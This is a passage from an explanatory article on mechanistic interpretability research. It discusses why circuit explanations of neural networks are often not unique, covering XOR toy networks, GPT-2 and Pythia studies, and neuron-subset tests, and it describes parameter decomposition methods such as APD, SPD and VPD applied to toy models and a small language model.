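Other interpretations differ only in cases that never occur. Under one labelling, the output neuron receives two values, a and b, which are never both 0. "Not a" and "b but not a" therefore give the same answer on every input, so both pass the consistency test.

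There is more than one explanation even if, as a sceptic could object, these counts are inflated. An analyst who allowed a third value wouldn't need to choose a cutoff, and could say that the neuron tracks how many inputs are 1. The four algorithms that fit the second network also form two pairs, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the intermediate variables turns one formula in each pair into the other. Counting each pair as one still leaves two different algorithms. In one, the output neuron combines "A or B" with "not both". In the other, the second hidden layer has already computed XOR, and the output neuron redundantly combines the result with "A or B" again. "A or B" also fits either of two neurons in the first layer.

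### Larger networks have more

Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, increasing the width from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of places where an algorithm fit from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm in exactly one place. The interpretation counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that included more than about 70% of the network.

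Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Training on noisy inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training longer made little difference.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* extends these experiments. It reports that wider layers and simpler tasks lead to a larger number of equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity are only weakly associated with uniqueness. This suggests that training a network to be sparse is not a reliable way to get a unique explanation.

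Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues found a way to show that many circuits can still fit the same weights. They trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three much smaller layers, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In the three small layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each one, combined with all of the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the full network.

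### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit the same weights, as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues also mention a dispute about distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to find directions in a network's activations that match an algorithm's variables. Critics warned that its interventions might activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

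Any location that works will do if the goal is to change an output. But to be sure that a network no longer performs some computation, one needs to know about the alternative explanations, even if each makes correct predictions about its own neurons. Someone who finds "A or B" in one neuron and removes it may have left another copy intact.

Others would make the criteria stricter, and one obvious way is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. "Smallest" is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit, using a toy network whose output is the XOR of five units, v₁ to v₅. The unit v₁ alone gives the right answer, while v₂ and v₃ always cancel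 each other out. In a circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing v₂ alone or v₃ alone can change the output, so both look essential, even though removing both together leaves the output unchanged.

Méloux and colleagues suggest instead that an explanation should account for all of a network's states, and that researchers should justify leaving a component out by showing that removing it has no causal effect. Researchers can make that test harder by choosing the ablations adversarially. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring several kinds of evidence at once, as neuroscientists do. They leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would guarantee a unique explanation.

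### A map that can fit any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, a variable had to correspond to particular neurons. Many researchers relax this requirement, because a network may spread a variable across several neurons. They first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, and then look for the variable in the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses linear maps, essentially rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and there is evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly, so allowing nonlinear maps seems natural.

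Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this goes badly wrong. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, with a perfect IIA. The theorem assumes that:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
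- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The XOR algorithm shows why. Suppose a layer has different activations for each of the four inputs. A flexible map can give these activations new coordinates, one of which is the value of P, while the rest record which input it was. Suppose we then take P = 1 from the source (0, 1) and put it into the run on (0, 0). The new coordinates then represent P = 1 together with the input (0, 0). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations that are not already in use, including ones that make the network output 1, as the algorithm predicts. Choosing the map this way for every combination gives an IIA of 1, whether or not the network ever used anything like P.

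Sutter and colleagues regard most of the assumptions as reasonable. They prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely lose no information about the input if one ignores rounding, but acknowledge that the second and third assumptions can fail in some settings.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so they also tested whether such maps can be learned from data. They trained a small network to take four vectors and decide whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?" One candidate algorithm checks both pairs. With linear maps, it fit the early layers much better than the third, and a researcher might have concluded that the network handles the two equalities in its early layers. With nonlinear maps, it fit every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even on untrained networks with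 random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Additional experiments suggest that the maps were not powerful enough in that case.

The second task was indirect object identification, probably the most popular test case in research on language model circuits. Given "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps fit it perfectly to models of every size before any training. They also fit it, though less well, to the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learn the task. In the largest model, which begins to learn the task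 around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

The IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. The maps had apparently memorised something about the names, so testing on new kinds of input can expose at least some false fits. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that generalisation should play a central role, but they don't have a rule for how complex a map may be. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

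Restricting the maps keeps causal abstraction from being trivial, but it does not make explanations unique. The XOR networks had many explanations even though the maps there did little more than apply cutoffs to neurons.

### Near-disjoint circuits in GPT-2

In 2026, several groups tested whether the results about XOR apply to language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between attention heads and feedforward layers, and searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

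They found two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. Only 96 connections were in both, while two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks, two good circuits shared between 5% and 11% of all the connections they used.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If each connection adds a small amount to the evidence for an answer, a circuit's total is the sum of its connections' contributions. Even 40 connections have about a trillion subsets. If each contribution lies between −1 and 1, all the totals lie between −40 and 40, so many subsets must have nearly the same total. Small differences in the total don't change the answer as long as the right answer leads by a comfortable margin. The argument assumes that the contributions are roughly additive.

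Some of the researchers' results are evidence against their conclusion that a task has no single mechanism and no essential core. In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 connections turned up every time, whereas 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have had none in common. Those 11 connections alone got over 90% of the examples right, and three of them alone got 86.7%. When the researchers banned these three, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

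They answer that the three connections look necessary only because the task combines two sentence patterns, which differ in the order of the names. For each pattern separately, they found good circuits without any of the three. Removing any one connection from the full model left accuracy above 99%, though removing any two cut it to about 31%. No single connection seems indispensable, but that doesn't rule out a small common core, at least for the task as people usually define it.

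The number of alternatives also depended on how much the circuit had to reproduce. With a different search method, two circuits could overlap by as little as 6% if they only had to choose the right name, but the minimum was 34% if they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### One mechanism at different grains

Perhaps these circuits describe the same mechanism in different ways, as two people might describe the same route through a city by listing different street corners. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue for something like this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, based on experiments with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

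Their models had to copy a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, and the correct next word was the target. The researchers made separate sets of prompts from rare words, common words and words in two frequency bands in between, plus a mixed set. They searched for circuits with ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one by one as long as the model's output hardly changes. Three searches on each set gave 75 circuits in total.

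Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and the rare-word circuits were larger. But connections found only with one set of words also improved performance on the others, and the connections shared by most sets were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping internal activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words also worked. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference in how the model copies rare words "phantom specialization". If two routes through a model are redundant, ACDC has to drop one of them, and small differences between prompts can determine which.

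To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models, and the tests detected the difference in all six. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task.

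Such results depend heavily on the level of detail. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hides most of the differences between circuits. Their own study compares connections between whole components, so it would miss specialisation among the features inside a component.

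A coarser description may also be less specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and feedforward layers with circuits made of single neurons, in five language models. It found that circuits of whole components were much more consistent across examples of a task, but less specific to that task. Researchers can therefore agree on a circuit by describing it coarsely, but it may then look much like the circuits for other tasks.

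### Do the alternatives do the same thing?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that different circuits are interchangeable. He asked what would happen if two competent analysts used the same software on the same model with different, equally defensible settings. He tested GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification. He varied seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation and the measure of success, and took every option from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

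Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

Part of the disagreement is due to circuit size, since the settings produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits under the same conditions. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the model does the task, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

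He then checked whether pairs of circuits got the *same examples* right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but two circuits will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the circuits all carried out one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same examples, but Mahale found a score of 0.015. He presents this result as a direct answer to Makou and colleagues.

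This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of his circuits don't do the task. About a third of them have only ten connections, and circuits of the smallest sizes were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whether or not working circuits are interchangeable. The search methods may be partly responsible. Mahale used methods that score each connection separately with gradients, which Makou and colleagues had avoided because they can select connections that don't join up. On the copying task, in models larger than 160 million parameters, one such method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

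Mahale's larger circuits are a better test. They reached about 95% accuracy, and their kappa still stayed below 0.05. But two circuits that are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90% of examples even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the low kappa reflects only the few examples that at least one of them gets wrong. The circuits could share a mechanism but fail on different examples because each is missing different parts of the model, or they could work differently. Kappa alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. Swapping activations between runs, as Makou and colleagues did, would be more informative.

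Another difference is that Makou and colleagues changed the words while keeping the method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method. A good method could find interchangeable circuits even if analysts who pick reasonable-looking settings often end up with a bad method. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and he has registered a plan to repeat it on a Pythia model.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

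Another kind of evidence comes from changing a few neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In one example from the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. He used groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

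Yavuz's questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is Simba. He counted the answer as flipped when the model scored "Simba" higher than "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
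|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Whether non-overlapping alternatives existed seemed to depend on how confident the model was. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-point threshold after seeing some of the data. Simple arithmetic could account for much of this pattern. If each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1 point, any four can flip the answer when the lead is 3, and the group contains three separate sets of four. When the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any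 two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. The actual effects were close to additive, so the group may look unique for one question and redundant for another without any difference in how the model works.

He also found that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying any information about the specific question. In a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, he selected 12 neurons for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result held for new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with ones from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The right answer's lead depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they were specific to any one capital.

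The neurons for the two-step questions did depend on the question. The same 12 neurons reduced the right answer's lead by more than 150% on the question Yavuz had chosen them for, but by only 9% to 18% on a different question. On reworded versions of the original question, the subsets kept almost exactly the same order from weakest to strongest. This suggests that alternative subsets remain alternatives when the wording changes, but it's less clear that they do the same thing inside the model. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets only by comparing the scores of the two answers, and did not check what the model would write. He did check four small subsets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four made the model write "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons.

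## Splitting weights into mechanisms in toy models

The circuits in these counts all consisted of ready-made units, such as neurons or attention heads, and left out the rest of the network. Linear parameter decomposition instead searches the weights for new parts, which have to add up to the whole network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the approach in January 2025. Its developers tested it on toy models, small networks with tasks so simple that the developers thought they knew which mechanisms to expect.

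### A network as a sum of parts

Write all of a network's weights as one long list, θ. Linear parameter decomposition looks for other lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has a value for every weight in the network, though most of them may be zero. A component can therefore involve several neurons, attention heads or layers at once. Suppose a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered across the network. Researchers hope to find a single component that contains only this fact. Removing that component should change the model's output when it uses the fact, but not when it answers a question about French grammar.

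There are infinitely many ways to write θ as a sum, so the method needs criteria for choosing one:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

Simplicity here means low rank. A rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, measures how far its input extends along one direction, v, and outputs u scaled by that amount. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A component's complexity is the sum of its ranks across the network's weight matrices.

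Dropping a criterion would allow useless decompositions. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and minimal but not simple. Treating each weight as a component is simple but not minimal, because the network uses a great many weights on almost every input.

A decomposition can meet all the criteria and still reveal nothing about how the original network works. Suppose someone trains ten unrelated networks, one for each of the original network's tasks, takes their weights as P₁ to P₁₀, and defines P₁₁ as θ minus the other ten. The components add up to θ, and one of them is enough for any task. To rule out such cases, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* defines "not needed" strictly, requiring the output to stay the same when the unneeded components are partly or completely removed, in any combination. This decomposition fails because leaving half of P₁₁ in place would ruin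 the output.

This approach assumes that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. The developers call this assumption parameter linearity, and consider it an open empirical question whether it holds for networks larger than their toy models.

### The copying layer again

The layer that copies two numbers could be split into a part for each number, [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1], or into a part for their sum, ½[1 1; 1 1], and a part for their difference, ½[1 −1; −1 1]. Minimality can decide between these splits if we know which inputs occur. Suppose only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, as in the input (1, 0). In the first split, one part outputs (1, 0) and the other outputs (0, 0), so only the first part is needed for this input. In the second split, the parts output (½, ½) and (½, −½), and the layer needs both, so the first split is better.

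If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split is better for the same reason. If both numbers vary freely, each split needs both of its parts on almost every input, so it makes more sense to treat the layer as a single rank-two component that copies its input.

So the same matrix has three different decompositions, depending on the data. Even if a theorem makes it possible to recover all of a network's weights from its behaviour, the weights alone don't determine which of the three an analyst should use.

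### Counting bits

The criteria come from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of some data is the shortest. Here the aim is to describe, for each input, which components the network used and how much each one mattered. Picking one component from a list of C takes log₂C bits. If each measure of importance takes α bits, and a component needs one for each unit of rank, an active component costs

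log₂C + α × rank.

For example, with C = 1,024 and α = 8, describing two active rank-one parts as separate components takes 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Describing them as one rank-two component takes 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits. On an input that uses only one of the parts, the separate version takes 18 bits and the merged version still takes 26. Merging therefore shortens the average description only if both parts are active on more than 44% of the inputs that use either.

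With α = 32, the threshold rises to 76%. With α = 0, the shortest description merges everything back into the original network, and if α is large enough, every component has rank one. α controls how finely the method divides a network, and neither the weights nor the data determine its value.

### Why not decompose the activations?

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations. Lee Sharkey, one of the developers of attribution-based parameter decomposition, described activations in an interview with Filan as the results of a network's computations, and the weights as closer to the computations themselves (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*).

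*Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives several more specific reasons. One is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary of features divides the same activations more finely. If a layer applies a single linear map, a transcoder (a wider, sparsely active network trained to imitate the layer) can keep adding features for ever narrower kinds of input. Each addition makes the transcoder's activity sparser, even though the layer still applies only one map. Parameter components have to add up to the layer's weights, so adding more of them does not make their activity sparser in this way.

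Another reason is that a list of features doesn't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Sparse autoencoders aren't trained to keep the connections between features sparse, and more features mean more connections to explain. A list also leaves out the features' geometry. In one sparse autoencoder, the direction for Einstein was similar to those for physics, Germany and famous people. The developers suggest that this is because the network applies the same "physics" mechanisms to everything in the physics direction.

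The developers also propose redefining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. Any network with weights can in principle be written as a sum of components, so the method needs no special version for attention layers. However, the toy models had no attention layers, and the developers left mechanisms for multidimensional features to later work.

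### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), finds the components by training them:

1. Start with C random components, each as large as the whole network.
2. Run the network on an input and calculate the gradient of every output, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight.
3. Use the gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output. This estimate is its attribution.
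4. Add up only the k components with the largest attributions, and run the network again with the result as its weights.
5. Adjust the components to reduce the losses described below, and repeat with new inputs.

The attribution of component P_c on input x is

A_c(x) = √(average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x) · P_c)²).

If the output depended linearly on the weights, each product in the brackets would be exactly the change from removing the component. Real networks are not linear, so the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, when an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one word, small changes to its weights barely affect the output, so the gradient is close to zero. But removing the weights could still change the output a lot.

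Training reduces three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the original output and the output with only k components. In some experiments, training also matched the activations inside the network, because different computations can give the same output. The third loss penalises the strengths of the rank-one pieces in each active component. It is a substitute for rank, which gradient descent can't reduce directly because rank changes in whole steps.

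APD takes a lot of compute. One of the toy models has 100,000 weights to decompose, and its 130 components each contain that many numbers, about 13 million in total. In the worst case, the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the compute grows with the square of the network's size.

The method is also very sensitive to k. That toy model computes 100 functions, each active on 1% of inputs, so on average one is active at a time. When the researchers set k to an average of 1, some batches of inputs had more active functions than active components, and more of the components represented two functions. When they set it to 1.28, there were usually more active components than active functions, and some functions were split across several components. They could choose k sensibly only because they already knew how many functions were active, which nobody knows for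 a language model.

### Random ablation in place of attributions

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the attributions with direct tests. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, and can use more of them than the matrix's rank. Each subcomponent of a 50-by-1,000 matrix takes 1,050 numbers to store. For the toy model with 100,000 weights, SPD needed about 210,000 numbers to store its subcomponents, compared with APD's 13 million.

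SPD then has to determine which subcomponents the model needs for a given input. It defines a subcomponent's causal importance, g, by how much of the subcomponent can be removed without changing the output. An importance of 0 means all of it can be removed, 1 means none can, and 0.95 means up to 5% can. Measuring this directly for every combination would take far too long, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict g from a single number, the projection of the layer's input onto the subcomponent's reading direction.

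On each training input, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1,

and runs the network with the masked weights. One loss penalises any change in the output. A less noisy version does the same with masks in only one layer at a time. Another loss penalises large values of g, since otherwise the easiest solution would be to declare everything important. The last is the faithfulness loss from APD.

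The copying layer shows how this works. For the input (1, 0), the first split can give its two parts importances of 1 and 0. The second part contributes nothing, so the output is (1, 0) whatever its mask. If the sum-and-difference split also used 1 and 0, a mask of 0.4 on the second part would give

(½, ½) + 0.4 × (½, −½) = (0.7, 0.3),

which is wrong. That split has to give both parts an importance of 1 to be safe from random masks, so its total importance is 2 instead of 1. Training therefore favours the first split, without anyone choosing a k.

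The random masks also help prevent the cheat with unrelated networks, because a component that exists only to make up the difference between those networks and θ gets a random mask on most inputs and corrupts the output. But a random draw rarely produces the most damaging combination of masks, so a later method searches for it adversarially.

Causal importance can be ambiguous when either of two subcomponents is enough to produce an answer. SPD can label the first as important and the second as unimportant, or the reverse, and with either labelling the network still produces the answer under every random mask. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the related point that a network may repair itself after losing a subcomponent it normally uses. Such a subcomponent is causally important by their definition, even though the output doesn't depend on it.

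Brianna Chrisman worked with Bushnaq and Sharkey on another alternative to APD's attributions, which decomposes the local loss landscape. This landscape is the way small changes in the weights affect a measure of how far the output is from some baseline. As Bushnaq and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, using only a few of them to reconstruct the gradient of this measure for each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their gradients should share a direction. The method still relies on the effects of small changes, whereas SPD tests what happens when parts of the network are missing.

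### Recovering the columns of a matrix

The simplest test used Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which compresses features with a matrix W and reconstructs them with Wᵀ and a ReLU. If only feature 3 is present, Wx uses only the third column of W. The other columns barely affect the reconstruction, because the ReLU removes most of the interference between features. So each expected mechanism is a matrix with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. A standard method such as singular value decomposition couldn't find these mechanisms, because it splits a matrix into at most as many parts as its rank. When W compresses five features into two numbers, its rank is at most two, but there are five mechanisms to find.

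Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a harder version with an identity matrix between the two steps. Every feature passes through this matrix, so it should count as one mechanism no matter how many features there are.

The table shows how well the components matched the columns of W. A cosine of 1 means that a component points in the same direction as its column, and a length ratio of 1 means that the two are equally long.

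| Toy model | APD: cosine | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its components were 6% to 11% too short, probably because APD can reduce its simplicity loss by making components smaller. SPD doesn't need this loss because its subcomponents already have rank one, and it penalises their importance but not their size. APD was also fragile on the smallest model, where it worked only after the researchers changed how they calculated the attributions.

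In the smallest model with an identity matrix, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for W but used only five. It split the 2×2 identity matrix into two subcomponents, both active on nearly every input. The spare subcomponents shrank to almost nothing, which is the best evidence in these experiments that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting.

The two pieces of the identity matrix have no meaning on their own, since many other pairs would add up to the same matrix. An analyst has to notice that the two pieces always work together and merge them. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by eye, knowing what answer to expect, and left a general method for grouping subcomponents to future work.

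### More functions than neurons

The next toy model was supposed to compute more functions than it has neurons, which the developers called "compressed computation". It has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, and its task is to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every input xᵢ. The developers expected each function to have one mechanism, spread over many neurons.

Both methods split W_in, the matrix of weights into the neurons, into one part for each function. Each part used nearly the same neurons as the original network did for that function. In a test of APD, the researchers removed half of the components at random. The output for an active input barely changed if its own component remained, but changed a lot if that component was removed. Some components also implemented part of a second function, so removing them harmed the output when the second function was active.

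The methods disagreed about W_out, the matrix from the neurons to the output. APD split it into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together, which amounts to one mechanism of rank 50. The researchers had not been sure in advance which answer was right. After seeing the SPD result, they concluded that APD's answer was wrong and blamed a poor choice of k, partly because SPD more closely matched the original network's use of its neurons. The "known" mechanisms of W_out were therefore partly a conclusion from the experiment, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

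SPD's decomposition also depended on a setting, the strength of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too weak, many parts of W_in were active for each function. When it was too strong, W_out split into roughly one part for each function, much as it had under APD. This looked like feature splitting, which parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid.

The developers later traced the problem to a mathematical bug. The function that computes causal importance should produce values between 0 and 1, but they had let it go slightly below 0 to help training. A subcomponent with an importance of −0.02 can have a mask that subtracts 2% of it from the network, instead of just removing it. They had thought this harmless for subcomponents that don't affect the output, but now consider negative importances a mistake. The bug makes the apparent feature splitting weaker evidence against the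 approach, but the paper's successful results came from the same version of the method.

### Mechanisms spread over layers

The researchers then divided the 50 neurons between two layers, so that each function used neurons in both. APD still found components for the functions, but more of them covered two functions, and it worked poorly on deeper models. SPD worked on both the two-layer model and a three-layer model with 51 neurons and 102 functions. However, the result depended on the random starting values, and in the two-layer model the parts of W_in were systematically a little too strong, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain.

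The definition of simplicity also favours mechanisms in a single layer. A computation that takes one rank-one matrix in one network may take several in a network that spreads it over layers, which makes it count as more complex. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* presents this as a flaw, because the aim is to describe the algorithm, not how the architecture happens to arrange it.

One toy model had known mechanisms because the researchers set its weights by hand. It approximated four trigonometric functions, each with its own ten neurons and its own on-off switch. APD did worst on this model. Even in the best of many runs, some weights that belonged in two of the components ended up in others, and some weights that were zero in the original were not zero in the components. APD's developers suspect that a hand-built network is harder for the method than a trained one. Bushnaq and colleagues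 do not report applying SPD to this model.

### The dispute over compressed computation

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina et al., 2025), which appeared in the same month as SPD, argued that the toy model with 100 functions does not do what its name suggests. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author, had helped to design the model.

The model originally seemed to share its neurons among functions because its error was low. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the square of ReLU(x) averages 1/6. If a network used its 50 neurons to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and the other 50 not at all, its mean squared error per active function would be 1/12 (about 0.083). The trained network's error was lower, at about 0.06.

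But the network also has a skip connection around its neurons. The inputs travel as 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and because these are not exactly perpendicular, a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore have a second job, which is to correct the leaks. In effect, they have to produce

ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the matrix M describes the corrections.

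Bhagat and colleagues removed the skip connection and added M to the task directly, so they could vary its size. Without M, the trained networks did no better than a network that ignores half of the functions. As M grew from zero, the error fell almost in proportion, though it rose again when M became large. To test whether M only helps training find a solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with M and continued its training without M. The error immediately rose to 0.083 or higher.

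They also found that the neurons mostly read and write along the 50 directions in which M is most strongly positive. Even weights calculated from M without training could beat the 0.083 baseline. They have not worked out the trained network's whole algorithm, but its advantage clearly comes from the leaks.

This makes the model a poor source of ground truth. The decompositions may still describe its weights correctly, because the researchers compared each component's use of neurons with the original network's, which doesn't depend on why the network uses those neurons. But testing a method on a network that probably has no computation in superposition can't show that the method recovers such computation. The same doubt applies to the two- and three-layer models, which have the same task and the same kind of skip connection, although Bhagat and colleagues studied only one layer. It doesn't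 apply to the toy model of superposition, which represents more features than it has dimensions but isn't claimed to compute more functions than it has neurons.

A version from 2026 does seem to compute in superposition. It has no skip connection, and training penalises the fourth power of each error instead of the square, so ignoring a function completely adds heavily to the loss. The trained network computes all 100 functions about equally well, and each function uses its own combination of five to seven neurons. The network's designers have worked out most of the mechanism and plan to test parameter decomposition on it.

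### Is there a true decomposition to find?

Filan raised a more basic problem when he asked Sharkey what stops APD from describing one shared mechanism twice, using components 1, 3 and 5 for one input and 2, 4 and 6 for another. The concern arises because APD minimises the number of components for each input, not the total number. Sharkey answered, roughly, that both sets would be pushed towards what the network really does, and so would merge.

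Faithfulness is another reason. If components 1 and 2 were both full copies of the same mechanism, their sum would contain it twice, and another component would have to cancel the extra copy. Partly removing the canceling component would then change the output.

Filan pointed out that Sharkey's answer assumes the network has a true decomposition that training can approach. Sharkey said he had not made up his mind about this. Someone who designs a toy model already has an explanation of it, and can reject a rival explanation that uses more components or more complicated ones. But that only shows that the designer's explanation is shorter. He suggested that there may be no ground truth even for a network one has designed, and that the best explanation may just be the shortest and simplest one.

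## Splitting the weights of a language model

Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms a language model contains, so researchers who decompose one can't compare the result with a known answer. They can only test whether the parts behave as real mechanisms should. In May 2026, Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Oliver Clive-Griffin and others. The paper presents adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a method that makes these tests harder to pass, and applies it to a language model with 67 million parameters.

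VPD keeps the basic design of SPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues tested on toy models, but uses a single large network to predict how important every rank-one subcomponent is for each token. Each matrix also has a remainder, which contains whatever the subcomponents don't capture. VPD treats the remainder as unimportant on every input, so the model has to work with or without it.

VPD makes two main additions to SPD. It searches for the ablations that do the most damage, whereas SPD chose ablations at random. It also penalises subcomponents for being important too often.

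### Why parts must be removable in any combination

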